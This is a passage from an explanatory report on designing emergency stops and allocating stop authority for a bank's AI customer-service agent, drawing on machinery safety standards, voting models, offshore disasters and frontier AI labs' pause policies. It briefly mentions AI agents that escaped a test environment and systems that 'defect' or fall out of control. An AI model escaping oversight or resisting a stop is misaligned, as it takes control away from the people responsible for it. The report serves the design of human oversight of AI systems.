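Resetting the stop must not restart the machine, only allow a restart by a separate command. The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), also rules out a restart until someone has reset every button that was pressed. If a call-centre manager and an engineer have both stopped the agent, neither can cancel the other's stop by resetting their own. At the bank, a reset must also leave the refund queue closed, or the reset itself would pay out the waiting refunds. Who may approve the restart is a separate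 decision.

An emergency stop is a backup and may not replace other safeguards. A good stop button would not justify raising the agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000. If the agent wrongly paid the maximum in one conversation out of a hundred, the higher limit would raise the daily loss from $40,000 to $400,000, and the losses would continue until someone noticed the problem and pressed the button.

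The stop must also leave other protective functions working. The Commission's examples are cooling systems and dust extractors, which may have to keep running. The bank's equivalents are its fraud checks and the agent's log, which should be kept outside the agent so that it survives when the agent's programs end. The log should show who pressed the button, what the agent did in the preceding minutes, which other programs it had started and which payments were still unconfirmed. Staff need these records before they reset anything. The 1996 edition has a similar rule for long conveyors. If the person resetting the stop can't see the whole rope, the instructions should tell them to inspect its full length and find out why someone pulled it.

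### Pressing it without weighing the effects

The least obvious rule, clause 4.1.1.6 of the 2015 edition, requires designers to ensure that a decision to use the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The clause before it requires the machine to stop in an appropriate manner, without creating new hazards or needing further action from anyone. The designer therefore considers the effects in advance so that the operator doesn't have to during an emergency.

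A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine cuts it. If the emergency stop also cut the chuck's power, the piece could fly loose. An operator who knew this would hesitate to press the button even with a colleague's sleeve caught in the machine. ISO notes that designers may need to keep such equipment running during a stop.

A stop that is merely expensive causes the same hesitation. The bank's engineer should stop the whole agent only if the chance of a real flaw is above 20%, but the clause is meant to spare the engineer that kind of estimate. The bank can lower the threshold by making the stop cheaper. If staff and a simple telephone menu could take over enough work to cut the cost of a stop from $200,000 to $20,000, the threshold would fall to 2%, and the chance of a real flaw would be higher than that for almost any alarm worth noticing. The engineer might still hesitate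 for fear of blame, which management would need to address.

Until the bank has such a fallback, its whole-agent stop won't meet the clause. Disabling refunds comes much closer, with a threshold of only 4.3%. The bank could use the refund switch as its emergency stop and take longer to decide whether to withdraw the whole agent, with a separate posted threshold for that decision. Customers would be exposed to wrong advice for longer, which is acceptable only if bad advice causes harm more slowly than bad payments.

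### What each button stops

A button's span of control is the section of machinery it stops. Under the 2015 edition, each button should normally stop the whole machine. Designers may divide the machinery into several spans when stopping everything could create new hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily. They must consider what a person at the button can see, hear or smell, who is exposed to the hazard, and what other hazards are nearby.

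When buttons have different spans, a worker whose colleague is trapped may hit the nearest one and stop the conveyor next door instead. The standard therefore requires that people can tell what each button stops, preferably from a pictogram or the button's location, without reading instructions. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, complains that the standard does not clearly define how the marking should look. A portable control panel may also have a red button that does nothing when the panel is unplugged. The IFA, a German institute for occupational safety, describes one solution, which is to light the button red only while it works.

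A software stop button can also leave parts of the system running. The bank's agent might start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, such as checking an account. It might also queue approved refunds for a program that pays them overnight. The engineer could click "Stop agent", see every conversation end and assume everything had stopped while the sub-agents and the refund program kept running.

| Part of the system | What can happen if the stop misses it | What the stop should do |
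|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | They finish their tasks and may issue refunds | End every program that the agent started, directly or indirectly |
| Scheduled jobs | The overnight program pays refunds approved earlier | Suspend the jobs and hold their queue |
| Credentials (digital keys that let a program use other systems) | Any program with a copy can still move money | Cancel them at the payment system |
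| Fallback routes | Traffic moves to another copy of the same agent | Block the agent under all its names |

If 300 approved refunds of $200 are waiting for the overnight program, a stop that doesn't halt that program costs the bank another $60,000. The Commission's guide covers the equivalent problem in factories, where a stop must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. If a production line has separate zones, work in a running zone must not endanger people in a stopped one.

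Emergency buttons need few and obvious distinctions, unlike graded settings, which benefit from fine ones. The bank could provide one button labelled "Stop all payments" and another labelled "Stop everything". The second also stops all payments, so a person who can't tell which is right can safely press it. A call-centre employee could have a third button inside the window showing a single conversation, where its position makes clear that it stops only that conversation.

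### Cutting the power now, later or not at all

Machines can stop in three ways, which engineers call stop categories. They come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, whose current edition is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016). Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for a robot arm:

| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
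|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | It stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | It stops in a controlled way along its planned path | On |

Cutting the power immediately is not always the safest or fastest way to stop a machine. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) explains that an unstable load may fall over if the machine stops abruptly, and a heavy moving load may stop sooner under powered braking than if it loses power. Most emergency stops therefore use category 1.

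An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to the 1996 edition of ISO 13850. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, likewise rules out category 2 when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can move again if its control system fails. The Commission's guide allows stops with the power on for operational reasons, such as a quicker restart, but the control system must then monitor the machine to make sure it stays still.

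An agent's credentials are its closest equivalent to motor power. Without valid credentials, a program can keep computing, but the payment system will reject its instructions. Suppose the agent is refunding $180 to a customer. To do this, it has to open a case, send an instruction to the payment system, wait for a reply, record the refund and tell the customer. The engineer presses the stop just after the payment system receives the instruction.

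In a category 0 stop, the bank immediately cancels the agent's credentials and ends its programs. The payment system still pays the $180 because the instruction had already arrived, but the case record shows no refund. An employee who picks up the case may refund the customer again. The bank can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number that the payment system will not pay twice, and by listing every instruction that has no recorded reply.

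In a category 1 stop, the bank blocks new refunds immediately but allows ten seconds for payments already sent to finish and for their results to reach the case records. Then it cancels the credentials, whether or not everything has finished. Ordinary payment software should finish the payments and record the results, because the agent may be faulty. The customer receives $180 once, and the records match the payment.

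In a category 2 stop, the agent receives an instruction to wait, and its credentials stay valid. If the alarm is false, the agent can record the refund and continue the conversation. But a sub-agent that missed the instruction could send another payment while everyone believes the agent has stopped. To follow the Commission's rule on monitoring, the bank would need a separate program that cancels the credentials if it detects a payment. This arrangement suits a pause while a supervisor reads one conversation, but it is too weak for an emergency.

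Half-finished payments are a smaller problem than interrupted conversations. At 14 new conversations a minute, each lasting five minutes, about 70 are open at once. Even if every conversation led to a refund and each payment took six seconds, only one or two payments would be under way at any moment. An immediate stop would leave at most a few hundred dollars in doubt, but it would cut off about 70 customers. The bank should spend more effort on handing over those customers than on making sure the last refunds go through.

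For payments, category 1 with a firm time limit is the better choice. If the agent were copying customers' records to an outsider, the stop should be category 0, because there would be nothing worth finishing and ten seconds could be enough to leak thousands of records.

### Stops that no person starts

Many machines also stop automatically. A light curtain shines beams across an opening and halts the machine when a hand breaks one. The Commission's 2014 note classes light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners as protective devices, which a machine needs in addition to its emergency stop. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, in the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, also lists protective stops separately from emergency stops and links them to sensors that detect people.

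The bank's equivalent is a trip, a rule that disables refunds when their number or value passes a limit. A trip can act within seconds, even at night, but only on problems that someone foresaw. The emergency stop is for all other problems, such as when a customer calls to report that the agent has just offered them someone else's money.

A trip that relies on one detector inherits all of that detector's mistakes. Plant engineers often install three sensors and stop the process when any two of them agree. Suppose each of the bank's detectors misses a real flaw with probability *m* and raises a false alarm with probability *f*, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three trip misses the flaw if exactly two detectors miss it or all three do:

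3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 3*m*² − 2*m*³

The chance of a false trip is 3*f*² − 2*f*³ by the same reasoning. If *m* is 10%, *f* is 2% and the detectors check refunds once an hour, the possible rules compare as follows:

| The trip acts when | Chance of missing a real flaw | Chance of a false trip per check | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector alarms | 10% | 2% | 2 days |
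| Any of three alarms | 0.1% | 5.9% | 17 hours |
| Two of three alarm | 2.8% | 0.12% | 35 days |
| All three alarm | 27.1% | 0.0008% | 14 years |

Two-out-of-three voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single detector. Acting on any alarm misses even fewer flaws, but it disables refunds more than once a day, and staff would soon look for a way to turn it off. In the bank's earlier figures, disabling refunds costs $30,000 and prevents $700,000 of harm. At those figures, acting on any alarm is cheaper than voting only if a real flaw is present in more than about 9% of checks, and an agent that faulty should not be in service.

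These figures depend on the detectors failing independently. If the bank uses three copies of the same language model to check refunds, all three may miss the same well-disguised error. If each detector still misses 10% of flaws, but half of those are missed by all three together, the two-out-of-three trip misses 5.8% of flaws, about twice as many as before. The bank would do better with three different kinds of detector, such as a limit on the total paid out, a model that reads conversations and a count of customer complaints.

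A human emergency stop must work with a single action, so it should not require a vote. Whether a less urgent stop should require several people to agree is a separate question, because people influence one another in ways that sensors do not.

### Where an agent differs from a machine

One switch can usually cut the power to a factory press, but no single switch stops the bank's agent. The model runs on the developer's servers, the conversation program runs on the bank's, and the payment system may belong to a third company. Cutting off the model doesn't stop the overnight refunds, and the agent can still give wrong advice after its payment credentials are cancelled. One click therefore has to trigger several separate stops, any of which can fail, in systems the engineer may not control.

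Factories with many linked machines have a partial solution. Leuze describes a central control that receives a stop signal from every machine and passes stop signals back to them. The signal drops to zero when someone presses a button, so a broken cable looks the same as a press. Similarly, the 1996 edition requires an emergency-stop rope to stop the machine if the rope breaks. The bank could copy this by making the agent's credentials valid for only one minute at a time, with a central stop service renewing them. The renewals would end if someone pressed the button or if the stop service failed. Even if nothing else worked, the agent could pay out at most about $2,800 in the remaining minute at its worst rate. However, a fault in the stop service would also stop a healthy agent.

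Stopping a service can also hurt the people who depend on it, whereas a stationary machine is usually harmless. A customer abroad whose card stops working may have no other way to pay for a hotel. The Commission's guide to the machinery rules exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if stopping it faster than normal would be dangerous, for example by making it unstable or breaking it apart. Its ordinary stop must then be easy to see, reach and recognise, even for people who don't know the machine. A hospital or an electricity grid that relies on an AI system may likewise need a prominent button that starts an orderly handover, just as a train with a fire on board should leave a tunnel before stopping in response to a passenger's alarm.

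For the bank, a fallback service can remove most of this harm. If one employee can handle 80 conversations a day, handling all of the agent's conversations would take 250 employees. But if only 5% are urgent, such as those about blocked cards and suspected fraud, 13 employees could handle them while the other customers wait. The fallback must not share the agent's fault. An older model helps if the fault is in the new model, but not if both use the same mistaken refund policy.

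### What the AI standard adds

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology* (2024), describes how a human or another outside agent can intervene to control an AI system. It leaves open who should be in charge, so it is little help in dividing authority at the bank. It defines a span of control as a set of points at which a controller can act for a particular purpose, which fits software better than defining it as a section of machinery.

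ISO/IEC count control as effective only if, among other things, its side effects are acceptable. But the rule for emergency stops is that a person should be able to press one without considering the effects. A stop can meet both requirements only if somebody judges its side effects when designing it. ISO/IEC also warn that some side effects are irreversible, and they define an atomic operation as one that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. The bank's refund is not atomic, because the agent can stop between making the payment and recording it.

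Under the specification, a system is controllable only if it can show its state to the controller as well as accept instructions. The bank's stop button should therefore report what happened, for instance that all conversations have ended and the overnight program is suspended, but that the payment system has not confirmed that the credentials are cancelled. Without that report, the engineer may mistake a partial stop for a complete one.

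ISO/IEC also define an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions. It can result from lost communication, a security problem or "system defection". Factory machines can also lose contact with their controls, but unlike OpenAI's agents, which escaped their test environment, they do not look for ways around those controls. A stop that depends on sending the agent an instruction is useless when the system is out of control. The bank must therefore be able to stop the agent through systems that the agent cannot change, such as the payment system that checks its credentials.

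## Deciding who may act and how many must agree

Once the bank has a working stop, it has to decide who may use it and whether one person is enough. Letting anyone act catches more hazards but causes more false stops, while requiring agreement reduces false stops but misses more hazards. The better choice depends mostly on how much harm a false stop does and whether the bank can undo it, so different controls on the same agent need different rules.

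### One approval or several

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared what they called polyarchies, in which any one decision-maker can approve a project, with hierarchies, in which every level must approve it. All decision-makers in their model sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. If two people each independently approve a given project with probability *q*, a polyarchy approves it with probability 2*q* − *q*² and a hierarchy with probability *q*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

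The same analysis applies when the decision is about a stop instead of a project. Suppose the bank's on-call engineer, call-centre manager and risk officer independently review every alert about the agent. Each recognises a real hazard 60% of the time and raises a false alarm over a harmless alert 5% of the time. If any one of them may stop the agent, the bank misses a hazard only when all three miss it, which happens 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

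| Who can stop the agent | Real hazards caught | False stops when there is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 21.6% | about 0.01% |

Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false stops, but the bank then misses almost four hazards in five. As with the bank's detectors, requiring two reduces both kinds of error, though it catches only slightly more hazards than one person does. Even that small gain depends on how good the people are. If each recognises a hazard with probability *h*, two-out-of-three voting changes the chance of catching it by

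(3*h*² − 2*h*³) − *h* = *h*(1 − *h*)(2*h* − 1),

which is negative when *h* is below 50%. If each person recognised only 40% of hazards, the vote would catch 35%.

In Sah and Stiglitz (1988), *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the same economists looked for the best level of consensus in a committee, weighing the two kinds of error against each other. The bank can do this with its earlier figures: $1,000,000 for an unchecked flaw, $200,000 for a full stop and $30,000 for disabling refunds, which prevents 70% of the loss. If 5% of alerts are real, the expected cost per alert is:

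| Rule | If the control disables refunds | If the control stops the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | $22,700 | $39,700 |
| Two must agree | $28,500 | $25,500 |
| All three must agree | $42,800 | $41,400 |

Any one of the three people watching the alerts should be able to disable refunds, but two should have to agree to stop the agent. If any one of them could stop the agent, the bank would lose $39,700, about $27,100 of it from false stops. Using both rules together lowers the expected cost to about $19,700, which is less than any figure in the table.

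For other costs, let *F* be the loss from a false stop and *M* the net loss from missing a real hazard. Letting any one of these three people act alone is better than requiring two to agree when the odds that an alert is real exceed 0.47*F*/*M*. This threshold is equivalent to a probability of about 2.1% for disabling refunds and 10.5% for stopping the agent.

### When everyone reads the same dashboard

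These figures assume that the three people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same dashboard, attended the same briefing or heard the most senior person's opinion first. Suppose they share one view in half of all cases, so either all three raise the alarm or none does, and judge independently in the other half. The table gives the share of hazards caught, followed by the share of harmless alerts that lead to a stop.

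| Rule | Independent | Shared view half the time | Always a shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 93.6%, 14.3% | 76.8%, 9.6% | 60%, 5% |
| Two must agree | 64.8%, 0.7% | 62.4%, 2.9% | 60%, 5% |
| All three must agree | 21.6%, 0.01% | 40.8%, 2.5% | 60%, 5% |

When the three people rely on the same information, every rule works more like one person deciding alone. If they share information in half of the cases, a two-person rule allows four times as many false stops as it does when they share none, and a rule that lets any one of them act loses about half of its extra protection over a single person. If they always share a view, the bank gains nothing by paying for three opinions instead of one.

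The bank can preserve some independence by choosing people who see different things, as its engineer, call-centre manager and risk officer do. Each should also record a view before hearing the others'. A form with only two options, "stop" and "carry on", takes a few seconds to fill in and leaves a record of who saw the problem first.

People can only agree to act if they answer. If each of the three is reachable at night 80% of the time, each has only a 48% chance of both answering and recognising a hazard. At least two of them will then recognise 47% of hazards, while one engineer who is awake will recognise 60%.

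### The unilateralist's curse

The main theoretical argument against letting one person act alone comes from the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagined several people who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would affect all the others. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because only one person needs to overrate it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much.

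The bank's engineer can make the same mistake. If 5% of alerts are real, an engineer who sees a hazard and considers only that observation should estimate about a 39% chance that it is real. When the only control is an off switch, the threshold for stopping the agent is 20%, so the engineer stops it. But if the other two have examined the same alert and seen nothing wrong, the chance is only about 10%, and the stop is a mistake. Mistaken stops become more likely as more people are able to stop the agent. If a hundred employees could each stop the whole agent, and each had a 1% chance of misreading a harmless alert, 63% of harmless alerts would end in a stop.

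Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. At the bank, someone about to stop the agent would first ask why nobody else has. The others' inaction is informative only if they have looked. At three in the morning they may be asleep, and during an incident each may be waiting for someone else to act.

Some people reject the principle more generally. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends people who act without permission and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that historical experience does not clearly support conformity. Rules meant to restrain reckless people also restrain someone who has noticed something others have missed.

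The argument applies most strongly to actions that nobody can reverse. An engineer cannot take back a model's files after publishing them, or restore a model after deleting its only copy. A false pause, however, can end as soon as a colleague has reviewed it. Suppose the $200,000 cost of stopping the agent comes from losing one day of service, and a second person reviews every stop within an hour and always judges correctly. A false stop then costs about $8,300. Letting any one of the three stop the agent now has an expected cost of about $13,700 per alert, compared with $25,500 when two had to agree beforehand and no review followed.

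The review won't always be correct, and an hour without service can do lasting damage to some customers. Still, the calculation supports a general rule that one person can pause the system and others decide whether it stays paused. It also supports a slow process for deletion, because there is rarely any hurry to delete a system that is already paused.

### A second signature from someone who doesn't know

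Adding a person to the decision helps only if that person can judge it. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the risk officer understood 10% of incidents in time and the engineer 80%. The bank stops the agent in 8% of real cases if both must independently recognise the hazard first, and in 82% if either may act alone.

The officer might instead sign whatever the engineer recommends, as an uninformed superior does in the model. The bank then catches close to 80% of hazards, but the officer's signature prevents few of the engineer's false alarms. This kind of two-signature rule either blocks necessary stops or is a formality, and the bank may not find out which until an incident.

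In Aghion and Tirole's model, when the superior hands over the formal right to decide, the subordinate takes more initiative and the superior loses some control. The subordinate's reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E* when the superior has the right and to 1 − *βE* when the subordinate has it. Here *E* is the chance that the superior is informed and decides personally, and *β* is the fraction of the subordinate's preferred outcome that the superior's choice would deliver. If *β* is 0.4 and the risk officer steps in half the time, giving the engineer the right raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.8. If the officer steps in only 10% of the time, the reward rises from 0.9 to 0.96, which would hardly change the engineer's behaviour.

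The bank therefore gains most from delegating a control when a senior person often intervenes and staff have stopped investigating because someone else will decide. When the senior person rarely intervenes, the engineer already has most of the real authority, so delegation mainly saves the time spent asking permission, which can be valuable during an emergency.

### Deepwater Horizon and a command that changed hands

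On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig run by the contractor Transocean, and exploded, killing eleven people. The rig had an emergency disconnect that was supposed to close the well with cutting blades on the seabed and then release the rig.

Two people shared command of the rig. According to the US Coast Guard's investigation report (2011), the offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. When the explosions began, authority did not pass to the captain immediately, and he asked the manager for permission to disconnect. Chris Pleasant, the engineer responsible for the seabed equipment, testified that he announced on the bridge that he was disconnecting, and that the captain told him to calm down. Pleasant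 activated the disconnect after the manager reached the bridge and agreed.

The wait probably did not cause the deaths or the oil spill. BP's own investigation (2010) found that the crew tried to disconnect about three to eight minutes after the first explosion, and that the explosions and fire had very likely disabled the disconnect system by then. The control panel responded, but the rig stayed attached. The blades meant to seal the well also had an automatic backup, but they failed to seal it. Investigators who examined the equipment for the US government found that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades' reach. The explosions and early fire probably killed the eleven men before a quicker decision on the bridge could have helped them.

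Earlier action might have made a difference. Mud was spilling onto the rig floor about nine minutes before the explosion, and the crew closed other valves but did not disconnect. Nobody knows whether the blades would have sealed the well then. The main failure in those minutes was that the crew did not recognise how serious the problem was, and no evidence suggests that they were waiting for permission.

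That failure had begun hours before, when staff from both companies examined abnormal readings from a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. According to BP's supervisors on the rig, a senior Transocean employee offered a harmless explanation, and the group accepted it. The presidential commission on the spill (2011) found no basis for the explanation. The agreement of several experienced people was little better evidence than one person's opinion, because they had all adopted the same explanation of the same readings.

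The accident is therefore weak evidence that divided command causes disasters, but better evidence that it causes hesitation. A rule that transfers authority "in an emergency" requires people to agree that there is an emergency before they know who is in charge. The bank would have the same problem if the product owner controlled the agent on ordinary days and the risk officer took over during a "major incident". It can avoid this by letting either of them pause the agent at any time.

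### Piper Alpha and managers who could have stopped

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental in the North Sea, exploded at about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, in a disaster that killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, sent their oil to shore through a pipeline they shared with Piper. Both kept producing after the first explosion, so pressure in the shared line could push oil back towards the broken pipes on Piper and feed the fire.

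Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported that the installation managers had the authority to stop production on their own platforms but were reluctant to use it (1990). Popular accounts often say instead that they had no permission to shut down. Claymore's manager kept the oil flowing for roughly an hour, although his operations superintendent urged him to stop. The pressure in the pipeline seemed steady, and he consulted Occidental's managers onshore before shutting down. Cullen had a strong impression that senior staff on both platforms had not prepared for an emergency of this kind. He recommended that companies consider the ability to command when they choose installation managers.

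An earlier shutdown would have reduced the supply of oil to the fire, but it is hard to say how many lives it would have saved. The gas pipeline from Tartan burst on Piper about 20 minutes after the first explosion, and the fire then grew enormously. Stopping the flow would not have emptied the long, high-pressure pipeline, so it would have remained dangerous even if Tartan's manager had acted at once.

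Piper Alpha suggests that clear formal authority is not enough. The managers had the right to stop, a working means of stopping and at least some warning, and they still delayed. Cost, uncertainty and fear of blame can all make a manager wait. But the superintendent on Claymore did want to stop, and if Occidental had also given him the right to shut down production, his judgement would have been enough. The any-one rule protects against a manager who is reluctant to act as well as one who fails to notice the danger, provided that the people who share the power are not all under the same pressure.

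### Who can order a large pause at an AI company

Stopping the training of a new model costs far more than stopping the bank's agent, and the decision usually rests with a few senior people. By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. Nine of these policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such conditions are of little use unless it is also clear who decides whether they have been met.

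Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee who oversees the policy, approve a published risk report every three to six months and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

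Requiring several people to approve a launch makes a dangerous plan easier to block, but requiring several people to approve a halt makes a dangerous model harder to stop. Suppose two people each independently recognise a dangerous plan 60% of the time. If both must approve a plan before it goes ahead, they block 84% of dangerous ones. If the model is already running and both must agree to halt it, they halt only 36% of dangerous ones. A company can therefore have a strict procedure for launches and a lax one for halts, even with the same two people in charge of both. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if its two decision-makers disagree. Any company could remove this doubt with a rule that either decision-maker can order a pause.

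The extra approvals from the board and the trust also protect less than one would expect from their number, because all the decision-makers read a report by the same staff. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending them internal criticism along with the report and giving at least 200 employees an unredacted copy. The trust can also request an outside review.

Anthropic has made its promises to pause more conditional. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, in February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Its current policy commits it to delaying highly capable models when it has a clear lead over its competitors and when there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other situations, it would "strongly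 consider" pausing. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decision-making. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends measures that are supposed to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leadership has formal authority and the advisory group probably has much of the real authority, at least when the evidence is technical and the leadership has no strong view. The leadership may have a strong view when a pause would delay an important product.

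At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). A separate council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board complements it. Approving a release is again different from halting a model already in use.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's two-week pause in training is the best recent example of a developer using such powers on a large scale. It followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems against attack and extend its monitoring.

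Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. This is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company then paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

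The controls were fairly fine-grained. When OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, smaller training runs and tests were continuing, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first so that the pause would not delay the research needed to end it. The large run restarted on 28 August after the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed paused.

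OpenAI uses "we" throughout its accounts of these decisions and does not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group recommended it, whether anyone objected or whether one person could have ordered it sooner. The company is more specific about individual runs. Its safety, security and research teams all receive the most serious monitoring alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is a false alarm.

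Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and safeguards, so they could both have been right. But the unilateralist's curse applies more naturally here than to a bank employee with a stop button. If several developers each decide for themselves whether it is safe to continue, the most optimistic one continues even if another pauses.

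Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Incentives can therefore also favour stopping, if the people a company most needs to keep want it to stop.

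OpenAI has since made it much quicker to carry out a decision about an individual job. A central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop a research job. If approval takes an hour, making that system faster will make almost no difference, and the company would gain more by letting someone closer to the job decide.

### Matching each control to a role

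Each control should go to the people who can see the hazard it addresses. Any one of them should be able to use it alone if a mistaken stop would do little harm and could be reversed. The bank should require a second person to agree when a mistaken stop would do more harm than the hazards missed while waiting for agreement. Once someone has paused the system, the bank should require senior staff to agree to anything permanent.

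For the customer-service agent, that gives the following division:

| Control | Who may use it alone | Whose agreement the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze or end one conversation | The customer, or the employee handling it | Nobody's |
| Slow the agent or disable refunds | On-call engineer, call-centre manager or risk officer | Nobody's |
| Pause the whole agent for up to an hour | On-call engineer, call-centre manager or risk officer | Nobody's |
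| Extend that pause | Nobody | Two of those three |
| Return to last week's instructions | On-call engineer, if the old version is known to be safe | The product owner's, if the old version has faults of its own |
| Withdraw the agent permanently | Nobody | An executive's and the risk officer's, after hearing from the product owner |
| Delete its records or the only copy of its settings | Nobody | An executive's, the risk officer's and the legal department's |

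The product owner has no veto over a short pause, because the owner has the strongest reason to put it off. The owner does know what a stop will cost, which is useful when deciding whether to extend one. If the developer that supplies the model finds a flaw affecting many customers, it should be able to restrict or pause the model without anyone else's agreement, because the bank cannot see that flaw. But the developer should not decide alone that the bank's agent is safe to keep running, because it cannot see the bank's refunds.

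## Turning the division of authority into software permissions

A rule about who may stop the agent has no effect until the bank's systems carry out those people's commands and reject the same commands from everyone else. A call-centre manager who may disable refunds but has no account on the system that controls them can only phone someone who has one. An engineer who received broad access for an old project may still be able to delete the agent, although nobody decided that they should. Permissions therefore largely determine who has authority in practice, and many of them come from a cloud company's default settings.

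### Users, roles and permissions

The usual method is role-based access control, which attaches software permissions to job roles and gives people those permissions through their role. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines it as regulating access to computers and networks according to each user's role in the organisation. (Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many servers.)

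A permission combines an operation with an object, such as disabling the refund tool. If *R*(*u*) is the set of roles that user *u* holds, and *P*(*r*) is the set of permissions that role *r* carries, the user can do anything in

⋃ *P*(*r*), taken over every *r* in *R*(*u*).

When an employee moves from the call centre to the mortgage department, the bank removes one role instead of searching through dozens of separate permissions. But a person who holds two roles has the permissions of both. An engineer who covers for the risk officer during a holiday might therefore give both of the approvals the bank requires to extend a pause.

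Separation of duties forbids this. In its static form, the bank never gives one person both roles. In its dynamic form, a person may hold both but can't use both on the same decision. The dynamic form suits a small night shift better, as long as the software checks that the approvers are different people, not just that they have different roles. A permission check normally covers one request from one account, so a two-person rule needs an extra program that holds the permission and uses it only after two different people have agreed.

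Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The call-centre manager should inherit the call-centre employee's power to end a conversation. But if inheritance followed the organisation chart to the top, the chief executive would hold every control over the agent while knowing least about any given incident, and anyone who stole the chief executive's password would get all of those controls.

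The principle of least privilege limits each role to the permissions it needs. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends it for people and programs. Applying it to emergency controls can go wrong, because a well-run bank almost never uses them. A security team that removed every permission unused for 90 days would probably remove the permission to use the emergency stop.

### What the hosting platforms offer

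Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an address that receives requests and returns answers. The developer controls the endpoint of the model the bank rents. If the bank hosted a model on a cloud platform, it would control the endpoint itself. It already has similar controls over its conversation program.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions* covers SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and hosting models. It lists separate permissions for changing an endpoint's traffic or capacity, updating the endpoint and deleting it, and an administrator can limit each permission to one named endpoint. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists permissions to update an endpoint, deploy a model to it, remove a model from it and delete it. In Kubernetes, the permissions usually apply to a deployment, which is a set of identical copies of a program. *RBAC*, an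 unofficial tutorial, lists the number of copies as a separate object, so a role can allow changes to that number without allowing other changes to the deployment.

| Action | AWS SageMaker | Google Agent Platform | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change traffic or capacity | UpdateEndpointWeightsAndCapacities | endpoints.update, for traffic | update or patch on deployments/scale, for capacity |
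| Replace a version | UpdateEndpoint | endpoints.deploy, then endpoints.update to move the traffic | update or patch on deployments |
| Delete the service | DeleteEndpoint | endpoints.delete | delete on deployments |
| Disable refunds | No such permission | No such permission | None, unless refunds run as a separate deployment |

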